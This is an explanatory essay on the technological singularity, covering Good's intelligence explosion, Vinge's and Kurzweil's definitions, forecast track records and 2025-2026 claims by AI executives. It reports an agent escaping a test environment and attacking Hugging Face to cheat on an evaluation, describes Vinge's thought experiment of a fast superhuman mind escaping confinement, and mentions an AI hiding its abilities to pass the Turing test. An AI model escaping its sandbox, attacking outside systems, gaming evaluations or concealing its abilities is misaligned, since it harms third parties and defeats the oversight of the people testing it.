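# The technological singularity: what it means and what part enhanced human brains play in it

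## What is meant by a technological singularity and an intelligence explosion?

The technological singularity is a predicted transition, driven by greater-than-human intelligence or by ever faster technical change, after which human affairs could not continue as before. An intelligence explosion is one proposed route to it, in which intelligent systems design more intelligent systems, which design still more intelligent ones, until the latest are far more intelligent than any person. The two phrases go back to short passages that appeared seven years apart and make different claims, though many writers use them interchangeably.

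### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

The older passage comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on early computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

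Ulam's account of the conversation is only that one sentence, and he gives no date for it. He puts quotation marks around von Neumann's remark just before it, that people might one day lose interest in science, but not around this sentence. It is therefore a paraphrase, and it does not settle which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The sentence already appears almost word for word in the draft in Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), an exchange of letters with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It describes technology in general as accelerating, without mentioning machines or intelligence, and Ulam does not explain why technology should accelerate.

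Irving John Good, a British statistician, supplied a reason in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

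Good's definition covers "all the intellectual activities", including engineering, so anyone who accepts that such a machine could exist must also accept that it would be a superb engineer. But the definition doesn't establish that each new machine would improve on its maker by enough to keep the process going. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without arguing for this step.

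Good dealt with two other objections. The first came from a science fiction story he had read, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that even an egotistical machine could improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money. But if someone could build one, he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine, for which the economics would be completely different.

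From this Good drew the conclusion that made the paper famous, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is easy to leave out. When the philosopher David Chalmers took up the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), he quoted Good's passage but stopped just before the condition. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but was uncertain whether that value was positive or negative. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make people redundant.

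Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. Neither forecast came true. The 1962 essay also explains "explosive" as development far faster than any science has ever seen, which is a claim about relative speed and doesn't involve infinity. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), found the same reasoning in a research report that Good wrote in 1959, already with the word "explosion" in quotation marks.

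Ulam's sentence and Good's argument describe different events, and either could happen without the other. If ordinary people invented things faster and faster for a century, until daily life became unrecognisable, that would fit Ulam's sentence but not Good's argument. Good's argument would instead fit a runaway among machines that design machines, even if it followed decades of stagnation. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term, remarks in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

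This contrast applies only to the two texts, because von Neumann had come close to Good's mechanism in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He started from the puzzle that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that complication can only decrease from maker to product, yet living things descend from much simpler ancestors. He proposed that there is a critical size. An automaton (his general word for a self-acting machine, natural or artificial) below that size can build only things simpler than itself, but above it construction "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of elementary parts.

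Good's intelligence explosion follows the same pattern. But von Neumann was describing complication, by which he meant roughly the ability to do difficult and involved things, and he admitted that he could neither define it properly nor measure it except by counting parts. His argument shows that a maker need not be more complicated than what it makes. Good's explosion also requires the process to be fast and more complicated automata to be more intelligent, and von Neumann's argument does not show either.

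### Where the word comes from

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because it grows towards infinity. For example, if *t* is the number of years from now, the quantity 1/(10 − *t*) equals 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and it is undefined at year ten. At such a point, according to the SF Encyclopedia, the equation ceases to give useful or meaningful results.

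Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", which has a narrower technical sense. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of approaching a single value or infinity. Both men knew the term, but it is unclear whether either meant it so strictly. Ulam's next paragraph describes von Neumann's habit of commenting ironically on history and society in mathematical language, so the phrase may have been partly playful.

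Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. When a massive enough star collapses, its gravity becomes so strong that light cannot escape, and in theoretical models the matter at the centre is crushed towards zero volume and infinite density. A page of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at such a point. On that reading, the infinity is mainly a sign that the theory no longer applies there.

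Vinge took his image from physics. In a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He evidently meant that forecasting fails beyond a certain point. The metaphor is slightly inaccurate, because the inside of a black hole is hidden from outside observers by the event horizon, the boundary from which light cannot return, and the singularity lies somewhere behind it. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his first use of the idea in print.

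The borrowed word "singularity" suggests two ideas, a quantity that goes to infinity and a limit on prediction, and people who use it do not always mean both. A large but finite change would be enough to limit prediction if it made existing models of society useless, just as a chimpanzee's experience of other chimpanzees doesn't help it predict what people will do next. Chalmers uses "singularity" simply as a name for Good's intelligence explosion, and he keeps the word even though he accepts that known physics would keep any growth finite.

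### Superintelligence

The term "superintelligence", meaning intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human, has largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Chalmers uses AI+ for artificial intelligence that is more intelligent than the most intelligent person by any margin, and AI++, or superintelligence, for artificial intelligence at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. A machine only slightly better than the best human researcher would be AI+, but would not yet meet Good's test of *far* surpassing everyone. In these terms, the intelligence explosion is the progression from AI+ to AI++.

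Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says Bostrom uses the word to mean a system that vastly exceeds human levels in virtually all areas. A program that can only play chess would not qualify, no matter how easily it beat every grandmaster.

All these definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers acknowledges that this is a simplifying assumption that someone might reject. For his argument, he measures intelligence by outward behaviour, which sets aside whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious. He also distinguishes intelligence from speed. A mind that ran a thousand times faster but was otherwise unchanged would get far more work done, but would be no more intelligent in his sense. He uses a separate term, "speed explosion", for a runaway process in which faster processors speed up the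 designers of the next processors.

Superintelligence is a kind of system, and an intelligence explosion is a process that might produce one. Engineers might also reach superintelligence through decades of steady work, without runaway progress at any stage. Good's definition refers to a machine and Chalmers's labels refer to AI, but the general idea of an intellect far beyond the human range doesn't depend on what the intellect is made of, so it could include people whose own brains have changed.

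### Enhancing the brain

Brain enhancement, or cognitive enhancement, means raising a person's mental abilities above their normal level. Some people use drugs for this. A healthy student, for instance, may take methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit disorder, to study for longer. Education is a much older method, and a child who has learned written arithmetic can do sums that almost nobody could do untaught. Genetic methods act before birth, for instance by choosing among embryos based on their DNA. Implants connect the brain to a computer through electrodes placed inside it. External tools add to what a person can do without altering the brain. Vinge suggested in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks together on any written intelligence test then in existence.

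External tools belong on the list because the writers who started this discussion took them seriously, but they are the doubtful case, since a person loses the ability on putting the tool down. Good expected that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and machines working in very close partnership would achieve the best intellectual feats. Others called such a partnership "symbiotic", but he preferred "biomechanical". He had in mind a mathematician using a computer as rough paper, or a chess player supplying the imagination and leaving the routine calculation to a program.

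The same intervention can restore a lost ability in one person and carry another past the normal range. Methylphenidate may bring a patient's attention up to an ordinary level, while healthy students take it hoping to exceed that level. With implants, the two aims also differ in difficulty. Vinge thought that a direct link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus. He thought that adding new high-capacity pathways to those the brain already has would be vastly harder. Engineers working on restoration can look at what a healthy brain does, but they have no superhuman brain to copy for enhancement. Clinical success is therefore weaker evidence about enhancement than it may appear.

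An enhancement can take someone beyond the normal range and still fall far short of superintelligence. A drug or a school that raised an average person to the level of a good scientist would be a remarkable enhancement, but people of that ability already exist. To be superhuman in even the weakest sense, someone would have to outperform the best human minds so far. Superintelligence, in Chalmers's comparison, is at least as far beyond those minds as they are beyond a mouse.

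In the 1962 essay, Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence would hit a ceiling below that of gifted people. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress in the sciences and arts would lie with "specially bred men and women", and the ceiling might last only until those bred geniuses set to work on it. He bet against there being any ceiling, but if there were one, enhanced people might set off the explosion. Other writers make enhancement part of the singularity itself. Vinge counts the close coupling of people and computers as one way to reach it, and for the inventor Ray Kurzweil the singularity consists of brains merging with AI. Good's main argument, in which machines design machines and human intelligence drops far behind, leaves open whether a somewhat better brain would make any difference to its owner. Enhanced people might therefore cause the transition,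 be part of it, or be left behind with everyone else.

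## How do Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil define the singularity?

Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil use the word "singularity" for different events. Vinge means the arrival of greater-than-human minds of any kind. For Kurzweil, it is the expansion of people's own minds when their brains merge with AI. On Kurzweil's timetable, Vinge's singularity comes more than a decade before Kurzweil's own.

### Vinge's definition

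Vinge first used the term "singularity" in its present technological sense in his *Omni* column, according to *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012). He gave his full definition ten years later, in a 1993 essay. He argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that this would change the world about as much as the rise of human life did. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would no longer work past that point.

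Vinge expected a break, not just faster progress, because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run such tests much faster would be as far from people as people are from other animals. It could also work on creating still more intelligent minds, which is the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described. Without superhuman minds, he thought, progress would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb.

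The essay gives four ways in which this might happen:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as one superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user reasonably counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

This variety made Vinge more confident, since only one of the four has to work. But he acknowledged that all of them except biology need better computers, so they are less independent than they look. He also based his date on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. By extending that trend, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates and wrote that he would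 be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

How much hardware a mind needs was very uncertain. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain in power. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity.

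### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. One, which he called "weak superhumanity", is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. He introduced the idea to answer Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the masters, and the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

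Vinge's "strong superhumanity" involves more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind running very fast would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. This is close to Chalmers's distinction between speed and intelligence. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that considering the strong kind would lead to better guesses about the world after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. He thought they might also copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem.

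The dog example may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of superhumanity. Unlike a dog, a person can invent notation, build instruments and return to a problem with better tools. People got from counting to calculus with roughly the same brains. A very fast human mind could therefore reach some insights that look like strong superhumanity, though this doesn't show that speed would be enough for all of them.

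### What Vinge changed later

The essay describes the change as an exponential runaway, possibly "in the blink of an eye". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) left the speed open. In a "soft takeoff", the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a "hard takeoff", it takes perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one. He also said that a singularity requires some regularity to break down, but doesn't require anything to become infinite. By then he called the event "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future.

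In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) reworded his definition to refer to technology with which people can "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. His 1993 essay already allowed for enhanced people, but the new wording includes them in the definition itself. The new definition is also strict, because a system that surpassed people in mathematics and programming but not in, say, writing novels would not meet it.

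Vinge (2010) kept the range of 2005 to 2030 but revised the list of paths. He dropped the separate entry for biology, remarking that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, in objects and in people, which together might amount to a superhuman mind. In 1993 he had compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but now he thought it might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared in a geologically short time. This suggests that many new kinds of mind would appear at once, instead of a single successor to humanity.

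### Kurzweil's definition

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which are simulated brain cells running on remote computers. People would then have millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He expects nanotechnology to make this possible eventually, as three trends converge: computing power is getting cheaper, scientists understand human biology better, and engineers can work at ever smaller scales. The book restates a forecast from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

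The layers matter because of how Kurzweil thinks the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, produces abstract thought. According to a reviewer for the Cato Institute, his theory is that the neocortex consists of small repeating modules of about a hundred neurons, each of which can learn a pattern. The modules organise themselves into a hierarchy, and higher levels handle more sophisticated concepts. On this theory, a brain with extra levels could have thoughts more abstract than anyone can have now.

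In Vinge's terms, Kurzweil is predicting strong superhumanity. He also expects greater speed, since neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, roughly ten million times as fast. But speed alone would produce only weak superhumanity. If the theory that more layers of neocortex produce more abstract thought is wrong, people could have all the computing power Kurzweil predicts without the change in thinking that he calls the Singularity.

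Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a shift too radical for people to comprehend at their present level of intelligence. He does not expect rates of change to become infinite, and he points out that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

### The law of accelerating returns and the six epochs

Kurzweil bases his dates on his "law of accelerating returns." He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. His main evidence is a chart of the most computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, the points lie roughly on a straight line. When he was writing, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years,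 which fits the doubling time of sixteen months he gives elsewhere in the book.

Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors onto a chip, covers only the later part of this history. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the trend had continued through relays, single transistors and integrated circuits. He therefore expects it to continue once transistors can't shrink any further.

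A reviewer in Nautilus objected that Kurzweil seems to think technology progresses in a straight line, although its history is full of diversions and dead ends. This is not a strong objection to his chart of the price of computation, which has stayed close to its line for eight decades through several changes of technology. It is a stronger objection to the rest of his forecast, because connecting a brain to the cloud also depends on biology and nanotechnology, and the price of computation is poor evidence of progress in those fields.

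Kurzweil places the merger in a history of the universe with six stages, or epochs, in which each stage arises from the information processing of the one before:

1. Physics and chemistry appear, with atoms and then molecules that can hold information.
2. Life begins, with DNA that describes a whole organism.
3. Animals develop brains, which store and process information themselves.
4. Humans build technology that does the same, from papyrus to hard drives.
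5. Human cognition merges with digital technology through brain-computer interfaces.
6. Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised to compute as densely as possible.

Kurzweil's scheme makes the singularity look like the next step in a very old process, whereas Vinge emphasises the break with the past. The scheme is not much help with dates. To show that the fourth epoch is faster than the third, Kurzweil compares the growth of the brain, about one cubic inch every 100,000 years, with the doubling of computing power per dollar every sixteen months. These figures measure different things, volume and price, so the comparison gives a general impression of speed but does not show a single quantity accelerating.

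Kurzweil believes that humanity is still in the fourth epoch. The fifth begins when an AI passes the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Since 1999 he has predicted that this will happen in 2029. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He argues that by the time an AI could pass, it would be far beyond the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide its abilities, because instant answers to any mathematical problem would reveal that it is a machine.

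Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper levels of the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, until the artificial part of a mind has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 he expects the increase to be in the millions. The law of accelerating returns connects these figures. With capacity doubling every sixteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years, which is roughly the time from the early 2030s to 2045.

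Kurzweil's date depends heavily on the threshold he chose. By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold increase would put the singularity in the 2030s, and nothing in the curve marks a millionfold increase as the right threshold. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every period, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. It therefore has no sharply steepening part, although Kurzweil writes that it entered one in the early 2020s.

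Kurzweil has kept to these dates. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that in October 2025 he told an audience that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. He again predicted a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045. In January 2026 he reaffirmed 2029 on the podcast *Moonshots*, this time as the date for artificial general intelligence, which he defined as expert ability in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from all of them.

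In an interview for the same podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil doubted that people would be convinced in 2026, the year Elon Musk had named. He had been less firm about 2029 when he told Science Friday in 2024 that an AI would probably pass the Turing test before then, but he still did not move the singularity earlier than 2045. This makes most sense if connecting brains to computers takes longer than building the AI.

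### Where the two definitions differ

Kurzweil's singularity would also be a singularity in Vinge's sense, because people with vastly expanded minds would be superhuman. But if a laboratory built an AI far beyond every human being in 2029, and nobody ever connected a brain to it, only Vinge's singularity would have happened. The two men also disagree less about timing than the years 2030 and 2045 suggest, because Kurzweil expects AI to overtake people at about the end of Vinge's range but doesn't call that the singularity.

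Vinge and Kurzweil differ more on whether anyone can understand the singularity beforehand. Vinge wrote in 2007 that life after it is as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. In 2010 he thought people still knew no more about that life, because the most intelligent beings would be beyond human understanding, but he was more hopeful about forecasting what would lead up to the singularity. Kurzweil agrees that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards, but he expects people's cognition to improve quickly enough during the transition for them to adapt.

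Vinge addressed this argument in the 2010 talk. He said many enthusiasts find intelligence amplification comforting because people who were steadily becoming more intelligent might find the singularity as easy to navigate as earlier technological revolutions. He replied that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that amplification might come gradually. Kurzweil's answer also applies only to enhanced people. To everyone else, an enhanced person could be as hard to understand as a superintelligent machine.

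In Kurzweil's definition, people are part of the singularity. AI becomes an extension of the person instead of a competitor. "It won't be us versus AI," he said on a TWiT podcast. Defining the singularity this way doesn't guarantee that outcome. On his own timetable, AI is already far ahead of people for some years while few of them, if any, are connected to it. Those years could go badly, and then people might never merge with AI.

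Vinge left open what role humans would play. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, and in 2010 he relayed an idea from the writer David Brin that is very close to Kurzweil's, in which computers form a "neo-neocortex" and the organic brain supplies desires and goals. But he also considered human extinction possible, and a world in which machines had replaced people would still fit his definition.

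Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. By Kurzweil's figure, computing power per dollar has improved 11,200-fold since 2005, so it did not level off on that schedule.

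Software could still prevent the singularity. In the 2005 talk, Vinge suggested that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same amount to software effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear gains in software. The signs would be large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law. In the Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of his talk on futures without a singularity, the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools.

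Kurzweil's prediction is easiest to test by its deadline. If nobody's brain works together with virtual neurons in the cloud by the end of 2045, the event he described will not have happened on time. The millionfold increase is harder to check because he sometimes applies the figure to computing power, which engineers can measure, and sometimes to intelligence, which has no scale that gives "a million times more" a clear meaning.

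### How their predictions have fared

Vinge's forecasting record consists mainly of one range of dates, which has four years left as of December 2026. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* lists his birth in 1944 and his death in 2024.

Kurzweil has made far more predictions, and he and others disagree widely about how many came true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives his own score for 108 predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 89 entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94 percent. On a list of 147, he counted 127 as correct, or 86 percent. Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* still used that figure in 2026.

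Outside assessors were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. In a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. In 2020 Armstrong published a second round, in which 34 people rated 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results as 24 percent true or weakly true and 52 percent simply false.

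Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the failed prediction still added a success to the total. Many other statements depend on the same growth in computing power and tend to succeed or fail together. Readers also suspected that Kurzweil used words such as "computer" and "typical" more loosely than his assessors did.

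Armstrong argued that even 30 percent is much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But he admitted that there is no good way to work out what chance would give. A comparison with how other forecasters in 1999 would have done on the same questions would help, but the scoring did not include one.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks more plausible now than it did for most of its history. He recounts that AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. This agreement does not prove him right, but he had held to his date for more than twenty years while most other forecasters thought it far too early.

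Kurzweil's accuracy varies by subject. In *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, *The New Republic*'s reviewer thought that many of his long-range claims about computing power had been very accurate. In the 2019 round, the assessors unanimously judged five statements false, including that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that fully convincing virtual touch would be widely available. A reader who reviewed the 2019 predictions in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* found that he generally did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he expected too much change. His forecast for 2029 is mainly about software, while his forecast for 2045 requires molecule-sized robots to work inside living brains.

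## Is the singularity one claim or several, and does any of them require infinite growth?

Writers use the word "singularity" for several claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Only one requires anything to become infinite, and hardly anybody defends it. But some of the equations do contain infinities, and because of this, some critics have dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible.

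### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI safety researcher who belongs to one of the camps himself, divided discussions of the singularity into three schools. For each he gave a core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it:

- Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge the future by the recent past will expect too little change. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which allow forecasters to date new technologies with fair precision.
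- Event Horizon is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as intelligent, so that future is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence Explosion is Good's school and Yudkowsky's own. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence then surges to far above the human level before it hits physical limits.

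The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a forecast, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too low, because the designers of new chips would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil's timetable has this problem because he expects AI to reach the human level in 2029, yet has computing power doubling at much the same pace until 2045.

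The strong Event Horizon claim is probably the least convincing of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing chess as well as it did. But a weak player could have forecast that Deep Blue would win.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means that ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he treats as the core one, it means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity.

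The longest list comes from Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a 2010 conference paper that collects nine meanings from the literature. They match the schools and senses only in part:

| Meaning | Claim | Nearest school | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Accelerating Change | Loose |
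| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next technology | Accelerating Change | Loose |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence Explosion | Moderate |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear, by whatever route | Event Horizon (core claim) | None |
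| E. Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes afterwards | Event Horizon (strong claim) | Loose |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans succeed humans | None | None |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis | None | None |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | None | None |
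| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity within a finite time | None | Very strict |

Only meaning I requires an infinity, and Sandberg says few people, if any, find it plausible. He names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception, because in Tipler's theory information becomes infinite at the end of a collapsing universe.

A singularity in sense D doesn't even require acceleration. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Hardly anyone notices the progress while the machines are far less intelligent than people. Then the machines cross the fairly narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, and keep improving. Vinge made the same point when he answered "Yes, but only briefly" to the question of whether computers would ever be as smart as humans.

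### Is the term too confused to use?

Sandberg mentions critics who think everyone should avoid the word "singularity". AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes the term as inconsistently used and no longer common among people who work on AI alignment. In *The Technological Singularity*, Eden (2016) reports doubts about whether a term with such conflicting accounts has any meaning.

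Eden replies that careful accounts of a singularity in this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity (a turning point in human history). This describes Good's and Vinge's accounts reasonably well. But it rules out several of the meanings in Sandberg's list, including the inflexion point, and it would not help someone who hears the word on the news work out which meaning the speaker has in mind.

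Each sense of "singularity" is clear enough on its own, and different evidence bears on each. Growth rates bear on accelerating change, and a permanent slowdown in growth would support the inflexion point. Evidence for an intelligence explosion would come from measuring how much AI systems contribute to building better AI systems, and whether those contributions compound. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, calls this a threshold that people can in principle check, because a system either improves its own successor without human direction or does not. In practice, the share of the work that machines do can rise gradually from none to all, so there may be no clear date when the threshold is crossed.

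The prediction horizon is the hardest sense to test. As Sandberg notes, experts are usually bad at long-term forecasting even without a singularity, so a run of failed forecasts would prove very little. The confusion between senses is a good reason to ask speakers what they mean, but it does not count against any of the separate claims.

### What people mean when they say it has begun

From June 2025 onwards, several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity was close or had already started. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon resembles Vinge's imagery, but Altman did not use it to mean that the future had become unpredictable. In the same essay he forecast that systems with novel insights would arrive in 2026 and useful robots perhaps in 2027,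 and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

Altman mostly meant accelerating change. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, with the singularity happening "bit by bit". He also brought in Good's loop, but cautiously. He called researchers' use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said this differs from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human help.

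On a podcast in July 2026, Altman dropped his earlier qualifications and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Researchers who objected were mostly using the moderate sense. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, in a comment that Shivam quotes, that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim, since a month earlier Altman had said that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. In the loose sense, though, rapid progress with unpredictable consequences is the singularity, and much of this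 dispute is therefore about what the word means.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, proposed a different test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity the AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them. His test is a sensible one for control, but Good's argument does not depend on it, since a machine that designed better machines only on its owners' orders would still set off an intelligence explosion.

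Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has used the word "singularity" in at least three ways. In January 2026 he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to LaPresse (2026). His comparison relies on the fact that nothing can come back after crossing the horizon, which is not the property of black holes that Vinge had in mind. He did not seem to think the result was unpredictable, since he went on to promise an age of abundance.

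A few weeks later, Musk called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Here he seems to be measuring the singularity by how large a civilisation can grow. In July he posted "We are in the Singularity". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes his evidence as AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. This meaning of the term is closest to the emergence of superintelligence.

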